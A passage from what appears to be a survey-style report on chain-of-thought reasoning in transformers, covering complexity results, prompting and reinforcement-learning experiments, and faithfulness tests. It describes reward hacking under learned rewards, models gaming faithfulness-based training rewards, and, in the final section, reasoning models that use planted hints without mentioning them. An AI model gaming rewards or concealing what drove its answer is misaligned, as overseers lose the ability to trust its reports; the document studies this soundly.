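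*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small transformers on made-up examples. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements, as with the cups. Without written steps, the networks needed many layers to solve the serial tasks or failed altogether, but a few layers were enough when they wrote out steps. The comparison task was remainder arithmetic, which is in TC0. A single layer could tell whether a string of bits had an odd number of 1s without writing any steps.

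### How much each number of steps adds

The gain from intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. The table follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and assumes a precision of about log n bits.

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Any job that means keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups, but nothing that takes a standard machine much more than n² steps |
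| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The rows for n steps and for powers of n come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). That paper left open the possibility that log n steps could take a transformer slightly beyond TC0, but the survey lists a tighter result that rules this out. For an input of a million tokens, 20 written steps would not really help with a serial problem.

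The row for P is the most striking, because it means that a transformer with enough steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a reasonable number of steps. But the transformer may need a very large number of steps. A method that takes n² steps on an input of 10,000 tokens would need 100 million written tokens, a hundred times DeepSeek-V4's context window. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running a large transformer for that many passes is probably impractical.

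### How written tokens replace a computer's memory

The proof for powers of n shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a small set of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state the machine enters next.

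A language model can't erase or overwrite its text, so it can't keep an up-to-date copy of the tape in one place. Merrill and Sabharwal have it write one token for each step of the machine, which records only what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose the first three steps were these:

```
Step 1   in cell 0, write X, move right
Step 2   in cell 1, write Y, move right
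Step 3   in cell 2, write Z, move left
```

Step 4 depends on the symbol under the head. The model adds up the moves, +1 +1 −1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It then looks up the most recent step at which the head was at cell 1, which is step 2, when the machine wrote Y there. The last token gives the current state, and the small network in the layer applies the machine's rule to produce the next token.

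Adding up the moves requires a workaround because attention computes averages, not sums. The head is at cell 1 after both the first and third steps, but the average move is 1 after the first step and 1/3 after the third. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing the average with 1 divided by the number of steps, then rescaling the pair to a fixed length. This makes the pairs (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3) identical, so the network can match them to the same cell.

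Li and colleagues use a simpler construction for circuits. The model writes one token per gate, looking up the earlier tokens that hold that gate's inputs. With T written steps, it can therefore compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention, in which each attention head ignores most positions completely and gives equal weight to the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and they store numbers in a fixed 16 or even 8 bits. The construction also changes how the network rescales its numbers between layers.

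A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues, included in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, shows that a transformer with softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine. But Brösamle and Eckstein point out that in this construction the number of written tokens grows exponentially with the number of machine steps. If the number of tokens doubled with each step, a 50-step calculation would take about a quadrillion tokens.

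Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is much closer to real models. It uses softmax attention and low-precision numbers, and the number of tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's steps and its input. By their calculation, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 would be precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens. However, the network's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the length. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since developers do build larger networks and rarely increase their precision.

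Other assumptions give the opposite result. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with fixed precision and no information about token positions. Because of rounding, repeatedly adding the same number to a sum eventually stops changing it. Further repetitions of a token therefore stop affecting the network, and its output either ends or settles into a loop in which no token occurs twice. These networks can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token but not whether it contains more of one token than of another. A set of logical formulas can produce the same output without reading any earlier output, so the written steps add nothing essential. The result does not apply directly to current language models, which encode position and mostly have a slightly different design. It is still a good reason to check the assumptions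 of any theorem that transformers are, or are not, universal computers before quoting it.

### Some problems need many steps

If TC0 and NC1 are different, even a well-trained transformer cannot solve some problems with only a few intermediate steps, however well chosen. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) proved this in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* for questions whose parts form a tree. One of their examples is the question of which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. Answering it requires finding the highest mountain in each state and its elevation, then comparing the results. Nested logical formulas have the same tree structure.

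A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve all questions of this type with about log n written tokens, but n tokens are enough. A deeper network can solve them without writing any tokens if it has one layer for each level of the tree. This is faster because the network handles all the questions on a level at once, but any fixed depth fails on a tall enough tree. Written steps let a small network handle much larger trees, but it has to work one token at a time.

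The proof leaves a wide gap between log n and n. For a formula with a million parts, log n is about 20 and n is a million. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), who establish minimum numbers of steps for a range of standard algorithmic problems, though for a simplified form of attention. On problems like these, training a model to keep its reasoning short will at some point make it less able to find the answer.

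### Working within a limited window

The constructions so far assume that the model can read everything it has written. For a long calculation, this requires an enormous context window, even if the calculation uses little memory. Solving a hard Sudoku by trial and error, for example, can take millions of steps, but at any moment the solver needs only the current grid and a list of the guesses it might have to undo.

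Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse a model that periodically stops, writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. This setup, which they call summarised chain-of-thought, is a mathematical model of a prompting loop with a bounded window. They proved that it can still simulate a Turing machine, and that the window has to grow only with the amount of tape the machine uses, rather than with the number of steps it takes. The total number of tokens still grows only in proportion to the steps and the input, provided that the model summarises often enough to keep the window from overflowing but not so often that it spends most of its time copying.

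In the proof, each summary contains the whole tape, the position of the head and the current state, so nothing is lost. Compacting a long programming session can lose information that is needed later, because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. The theorem shows that a short window doesn't have to limit how long a system can reason, as long as everything the rest of the task depends on fits in the summary.

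Brösamle and Eckstein tested the idea on difficult Sudokus by training small transformers to imitate a standard search program. With summaries, a six-layer network learned the method well. A network of the same size without summaries, trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens, performed poorly long before reaching that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, as their theory suggested. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the remedy that the earlier theorems suggested, made almost no difference.

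A larger network that used summaries was trained only on puzzles that the search program could solve within 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. This is impressive, but the researchers supplied both the search method and the format of the summaries, so the network did not have to learn for itself how to solve a Sudoku or which information to keep.

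### Iterating without writing

A model can also take more steps without writing anything. A forward pass produces a long list of numbers at each position, and the model normally uses these lists to choose one token. In latent thought, the network takes the lists as input and runs again. A design called Coconut feeds back only the list at the last position, in place of the next token, while a looped transformer feeds back the lists at every position.

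Latent thought lets far more information through at each step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the internal lists can hold the results of many calculations at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that, for calculations made of many small operations, the number of written steps grows with the total number of operations, while the number of latent steps grows only with the longest chain of operations that depend on each other.

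With the pairing method, combining 64 cup swaps takes 63 operations but only six rounds. In Xu and Sato's experiment on a problem of this type with 64 items, a looped transformer scored 0.8% with four iterations and 100% with six. A model with written steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. Guessing among the 120 possible orders of five cups would also score 0.8%, so both models' lower scores were no better than chance.

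Xu and Sato proved that the difference holds generally for problems that parallelise well, if certain complexity classes are distinct. After log n iterations, latent thought can solve problems that no model can solve with log n written tokens. Their proof allows the network to grow with the input and to differ for each input length. The comparison also slightly favours latent thought, because a looped transformer recalculates the whole text at every iteration, while a model that writes processes only one new token at each step. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, because the looped version makes better use of parallel hardware.

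Written steps have an advantage on problems where random choices help. Suppose we want to estimate how many ways of filling in a form satisfy at least one of a long list of conditions. There are too many to check one by one, but a well-designed random sample gives a good estimate. A model that writes out its steps can sample because it chooses each token partly at random. In Xu and Sato's definition, latent thought involves no random choices until the model outputs a token. They proved that latent thought therefore cannot match written steps on some counting problems, assuming that random methods are more powerful than non-random ones for this purpose.

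This advantage depends heavily on how latent thought is defined. A designer could presumably feed random numbers into a latent loop, and the proof would no longer apply. Latent thought's advantage on parallel problems looks more robust, because it comes from how little information a token can hold. But a developer who chose latent thought for its efficiency would lose the written record of how the model reached its answer.

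### What the theorems leave open

The positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say this explicitly, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on tasks like tracking the cups, even where a construction shows a solution exists. In the experiments here, researchers usually made training easier by showing the network every step of a known method. Someone who wants a model to prove a new theorem or run a company has no such list of steps to give it. The negative results also apply to trained models, since training can't find weights that don't exist.

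The constructions also assume that the model writes the correct token every time. If the model writes one wrong order in the list of cups, every later order will normally be wrong too, unless it goes back and checks. A proof about ideal weights gives no estimate of how often a trained model will make such a mistake.

The theorems weaken one version of the component claim. If the model can write without limit, adding a calculator or an external memory does not let it compute anything new. These tools may still make the work more reliable or reduce the computation it takes by a lot, and they can supply information the model never had. The component claim is better supported for a single forward pass, but only for long enough inputs and only if the usual assumptions about complexity classes are correct.

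Universality in this sense is also very common. A 1985 home computer with unlimited memory would have it, and nobody would call that computer intelligent. For every program, there are weights that make a transformer carry it out, including any program that would count as generally intelligent, if one exists. The theorems do not describe such a program or show whether a network would ever learn it by predicting text and earning rewards.

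## Experiments on chain-of-thought prompts and trained reasoning

In theory, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can solve problems that it can't solve in a single forward pass. Experiments since 2022 have measured how much these steps help real models. In the earliest experiments, researchers asked for the steps in the prompt. Developers have since trained models to write them without being asked.

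### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues ran their best-known tests on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that mostly take several steps. They compared a standard prompt, which gave example questions with only the answers, with a chain-of-thought prompt, which had eight examples with the working written out by hand. The models' weights stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the prompt.

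| Model | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with working |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

PaLM was a Google model, and Codex here is an early OpenAI model for writing code, not the later programming assistant of the same name. With chain-of-thought prompts, the largest PaLM more than tripled its score, while the smallest did slightly worse. Small models tended to write fluent reasoning that made no sense.

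The benefit also depended on the problem. The largest PaLM model scored 94.1% on one-step problems with either prompt, but chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several steps.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra text helps only because the network runs more times before it answers. They had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots in place of the working. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, against 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with real working. This fits the theory, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it cannot pass on an intermediate result. Writing the working after the answer did not help either (6.1%).

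The wording of the examples in a prompt sometimes had a large effect on performance. In one task, LaMDA had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. It scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. So a model's failure with one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

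### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much of the same benefit without any examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. A short program then added that text to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and ran the model again to get a final answer. This is a tiny prompting loop by this report's definition.

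On MultiArith, a version of GPT-3 scored 17.7% without the added sentence "Let's think step by step" and 78.7% with it. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight worked examples instead, it scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence contains no mathematics or information about the problem, so the ability to solve these problems must have come from the weights.

Some of the apparent gains came from the wording used to request the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy seemed to rise from 12.7% without reasoning steps to 54.8% with them. Guessing would score about half, so the low baseline presumably reflects answers in the wrong format. When Kojima and colleagues used the phrase "The answer is" instead, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. With the same phrase, accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 12.5% to 40.5%.

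### Sampling many chains and taking a vote

These experiments used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token, producing one chain of thought per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 chains with some randomness and took the most common final answer. The model still did all the reasoning, since the program around it only counted the final answers. This method raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

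Voting across chains removes scattered mistakes but not ones that many chains share. With 40 chains, if 40% reach the right answer and 15% reach the most common wrong one, the right answer should win by about 16 votes to 6. But if 30% are right and 50% make the same mistake, the vote will usually be wrong, even though a single chain would be right 30% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given to its chain. The best version scored 74.1%, almost the same as simple counting, because the model gave its right and wrong chains similar probabilities, which made them of little use for checking answers. The method also requires 40 times as much computation, and it works only when a program can tell whether two answers agree, so it would not help with an essay.

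### Most of the benefit is in mathematics and logic

By 2024 many developers assumed that written steps would improve almost any kind of reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by searching 4,642 conference papers. They found 1,218 direct comparisons of results with and without written steps, in 110 papers.

| Type of task | Average gain from chain-of-thought |
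|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, such as sorting words or tracking objects | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points (from 56.1% to 56.8%) |

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, they found a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor, where mathematical questions accounted for most of the benefit.

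Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from calculation. A model first turned each mathematics problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. In one condition it then answered immediately, in another it worked through the program in writing, and in a third a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the benefit. Working through it in writing helped much more, and the interpreter did best in most cases. Sprague and colleagues called chain-of-thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to tools like the interpreter.

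This is good evidence for a limited form of Marcus's position, since software that follows exact rules helped these models calculate more reliably. The models still had to understand the question and write the program. The result does not support adding symbolic software everywhere, because no comparable tool exists for the tasks where writing out steps helped little, such as commonsense questions.

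The study covered prompted models that predate the first reasoning models, and it left out long-horizon planning. Even the small average gain on other tasks may overstate the benefit of chain-of-thought, because Sprague and colleagues did not give direct answers the same amount of computation.

### Tasks where step-by-step prompts lower accuracy

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested models on nine benchmarks in which they had to infer a rule from examples. Some benchmarks used grids of symbols before and after an unexplained change, and others used sentences in English and an invented language. Direct answers beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 percentage points on average, and the gap grew as the prompt included more examples. Elaborate methods did even worse. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, scored 9.6 points below direct answers.

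People can often continue a pattern correctly without being able to describe the rule, and the same may be true of language models. If a model first writes down a wrong rule, that rule is in its context when it answers. But the paper excluded reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because they could not answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games makes it unlikely that written reasoning is generally bad for finding rules.

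### How reinforcement learning replaced the prompt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems with checkable answers, made it unnecessary to ask for reasoning steps in the prompt. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

The reward depends only on the final answer, but training changes the probability of every token in the response. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, and in four of them it happens to check its work. Three of those four are right, compared with three of the other 12. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group formula from *DeepSeek-R1* gives:

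```
Mean reward                6/16 = 0.375     standard deviation = 0.484
Each right answer          (1 - 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
Each wrong answer          (0 - 0.375) / 0.484 = -0.77

4 answers with a check     3 x 1.29 - 1 x 0.77 = +3.1
12 answers without one     3 x 1.29 - 9 x 0.77 = -3.1
```

Training pushes the model towards checking, although nobody rewarded it for that. Over many problems, a model that checked occasionally can come to check regularly.

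DeepSeek first applied this to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages, chiefly English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company used a longer procedure, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes in its updated version:

1. DeepSeek trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
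2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards for correct answers, the right format and consistent language.
3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the best and mixed them with material on other tasks, such as writing. It then trained on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of requests, with further rewards from neural networks that estimate which answers people would prefer.

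The survey argues that the last stage was feasible only because the earlier ones had already made the reasoning reliable. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* notes that rewards from neural networks are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without doing the task properly. Developers cannot easily avoid this problem by using fixed rules instead, because such rules are hard to extend to complex tasks. This limits how much of a scaffold's work a model can be trained to do itself.

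### What prompts and longer reasoning still add

Reasoning models already write out steps, so telling them to do so helps less and may even reduce accuracy. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a fall in accuracy of up to 36.3% when researchers used chain-of-thought prompting with o1-preview. But it describes the baseline both as a different model, GPT-4o, and as prompting without examples, so the fall may reflect a difference between models rather than the effect of the prompt.

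The guide recommends telling newer models such as Opus 4.6 to "think hard", because results were less consistent when the model set its own effort. This advice is based on the writers' experience rather than a controlled test, and it concerns how long the model reasons, not whether it writes out steps.

Users can switch trained reasoning on and off in some models, which allows a cleaner comparison. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared the two settings on tasks about individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and lower with it. Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four tasks, but its scores were already near perfect, which left little room for reasoning to help.

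The paper also credits reasoning for DeepSeek-R1-32B's 99.8% score at finding the longest string in a list. This evidence is weaker because the model always reasons, and the paper had no version without reasoning for comparison.

Results on everyday reasoning are mixed too. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt performance on some trick questions about physics and wording, apparently because further reasoning sometimes led the model to change a correct first answer to a wrong one.

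*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Part of that fall could occur because models write more on problems they find hard. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning went with failure there as well, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests more directly that the extra length itself caused some of the failures.

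According to the survey, reasoning models sometimes write tens or hundreds of times as much text as other models on trivial problems, with very little gain in accuracy. The longer responses keep the user waiting and take up more space in the context window.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it gained in pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On several mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better when k was small, but the base models consistently overtook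 them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model can solve both problems, and a user with a reliable verifier could pick out its rare successes. On this reading, training made the model more likely to produce some solutions it could already produce and caused it to lose others.

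*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training might be limited in this way. If all 16 of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, they all receive the same score, so training favours none of them. The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, where it most needs a new approach. The paper argues that developers have to provide some outside structure first, and it proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

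One objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their advantage at every value of k. The objection is serious, but judging a chain of reasoning is much less certain than checking a number.

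Another reply comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which took the problems a base model had failed in all 256 tries and retested them throughout standard training. A meaningful share became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. As training continued, the model also stopped being able to solve some problems it had solved before. These losses increasingly cancelled out the gains, so pass@256 can fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

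A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, though rarely. The paper's second experiment is harder to explain this way. It trained the model only on problems the base model had failed in all eight tries, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

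*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight. Training on shorter problems that the model can already solve could produce that improvement without teaching it any new kind of step. Researchers could describe the result as a sharper version of old skills or as a new ability, since the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

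Studies of models' internals tend to suggest that models already had much of the ability before being trained to reason. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved arithmetic by changing the model's final output probabilities, without reshaping its internal representation of reasoning errors. This finding may not extend beyond arithmetic to longer proofs or programs.

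In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed a model's internal state without training it. Across 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% when it answered directly and 69% with chain-of-thought. For each question, they made a single adjustment to the model's last internal state before it began a direct answer. Average accuracy rose to 85%, with about a tenth as many tokens as chain-of-thought.

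The researchers calculated each adjustment from internal states that had led to right and wrong answers on the same question, so they had to know the correct answer in advance. The experiment shows that the network can reach the right answer from a suitable starting state, but not that it could find that state on its own.

The dispute also affects how much a scaffold can help a model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a verifier are most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally. If training removes those occasional successes, the model can become less useful inside an agent even as its accuracy on a single try improves. The paper recommends reporting which problems a model no longer solves after training, as well as its final score. Outside researchers can make this comparison only when a developer has released both the base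 model and the trained one, which rules out most of the leading commercial models.

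## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model that writes out its working and then answers correctly may not have needed the working. Even if it did, the working may leave out something that determined the answer. Researchers often discuss both problems under the name "faithfulness", but each needs its own kind of experiment. Researchers test whether a model needs its working by changing or removing it and checking whether the answer changes. Testing whether the working reports what determined the answer requires knowing what determined it, so researchers usually add something to the question that is intended to influence the answer.

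Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the question also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy that total and answer 32 without mentioning where it came from, so a reader would take the error for bad arithmetic.

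### Cutting the text short and inserting errors

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard tests of whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. The study used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the model's reasoning averaged four sentences.

The first test cut off each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gave the same answer with one sentence as with four, the last three probably made no difference.

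In the second, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, then let the model write the rest. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working, and the model then calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model picked 4.67%.

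The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
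| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could already answer. On LogiQA, unusually, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so it must have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

Both tests have weaknesses. If the answer stays the same after an inserted mistake, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and corrected the mistake. *CRoS* (2026) shows that models improved their scores by reasoning worse when developers used the tests as training rewards. Models rewarded when an inserted mistake changed their answer learned to explore and correct themselves less. Models rewarded when a cut changed their answer learned to write shorter, less informative chains, which left them guessing more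 often.

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and they may need only part of each one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked for the point in each chain at which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, could already give its final answer. On problems from the 2025 AIME, corrupting the numbers before that point did much more damage than corrupting those after it. After that point, the model often appeared to question or recheck its answer, but these passages had little or no effect on the result.

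The amount of padding in a chain of thought depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut chains short in eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks, at points where the model seemed to have settled on an answer. This removed padding on simple questions, but on questions that needed a lot of calculation it removed work the model was still doing.

### Replacing the words with dots

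Researchers replace the written reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to test whether the extra forward passes help by themselves. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots did not improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA.

In principle, though, dots can help, because the network also computes at every dot and later positions can use the results. Dots let it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer series in which each calculation depends on the one before.

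Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer on a problem that suits this. The input is a list of digit pairs, and the question is whether any three of them add up to 00 when each column is added separately and only the last digit is kept. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes:

```
First digits     1 + 7 + 2 = 10, keep 0
Second digits    0 + 3 + 7 = 10, keep 0
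```

One way to solve the problem is to add every possible pair of items, then check whether a third item completes any of the sums. Each dot can handle one pair without waiting for the others. The network reached 100% accuracy with dots but did badly without them, even after five times as many training steps.

The network learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions that listed these sums in a fixed order. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Dots also cannot get around the theoretical limit on a single forward pass, so they would not help a model follow a long enough list of cup swaps. Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

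This was out of date by late 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that filler tokens greatly improved the most capable models' performance on questions that require chaining several facts together, although none of the models he tested had special training in using filler. Repeating the question worked about as well. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that in his tests, counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

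Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two large open models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning to write chains of thought.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler → filler | Kimi K2, no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name that takes two steps to find | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
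| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but filler in scrambled order helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, since the network can't start processing a question it hasn't reached. But Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

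The researchers also translated the network's internal numbers at each dot into the tokens they most resembled. For tungsten and carbon, the first few dots would hold 74, later ones would hold 6, and the sum, 80, would appear in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, the two facts were usually there but the sum was missing. To check that the answer depended on the internal numbers, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, but only 6% of cases produced the answer to the system the numbers came from, so the copying mostly disrupted the calculation.

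### Allowing no written reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model needs written reasoning is to make it answer without any. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) measured how much accuracy eleven recent models lost this way on several kinds of puzzle. Most of the models lost a lot when multiplying large numbers, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost between 44 and 56. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without written steps, but gpt-oss-120b needed them. Whether a task requires written reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

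Written reasoning still improves results in competition mathematics. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its built-in reasoning switched off, scored 39.4% on problems from HMMT, an American competition for school students. Asking it to write steps in its visible answer raised the score to 60.6%. The lower figure may overstate what the network can do without written steps, since a model can still put some working in its answer when built-in reasoning is off. Even so, the model solved more than a third of the problems without a long private chain of reasoning, which means it does a good deal of mathematics in very few steps.

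### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment on what the text reports, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or a line of hidden data that gives the answer as A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

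faithfulness rate = switches where the text mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) ran this test on reasoning models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful chains also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

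Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 53.9% for a user's or expert's opinion and 35.5% for hints that relied on consistency.

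These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements.

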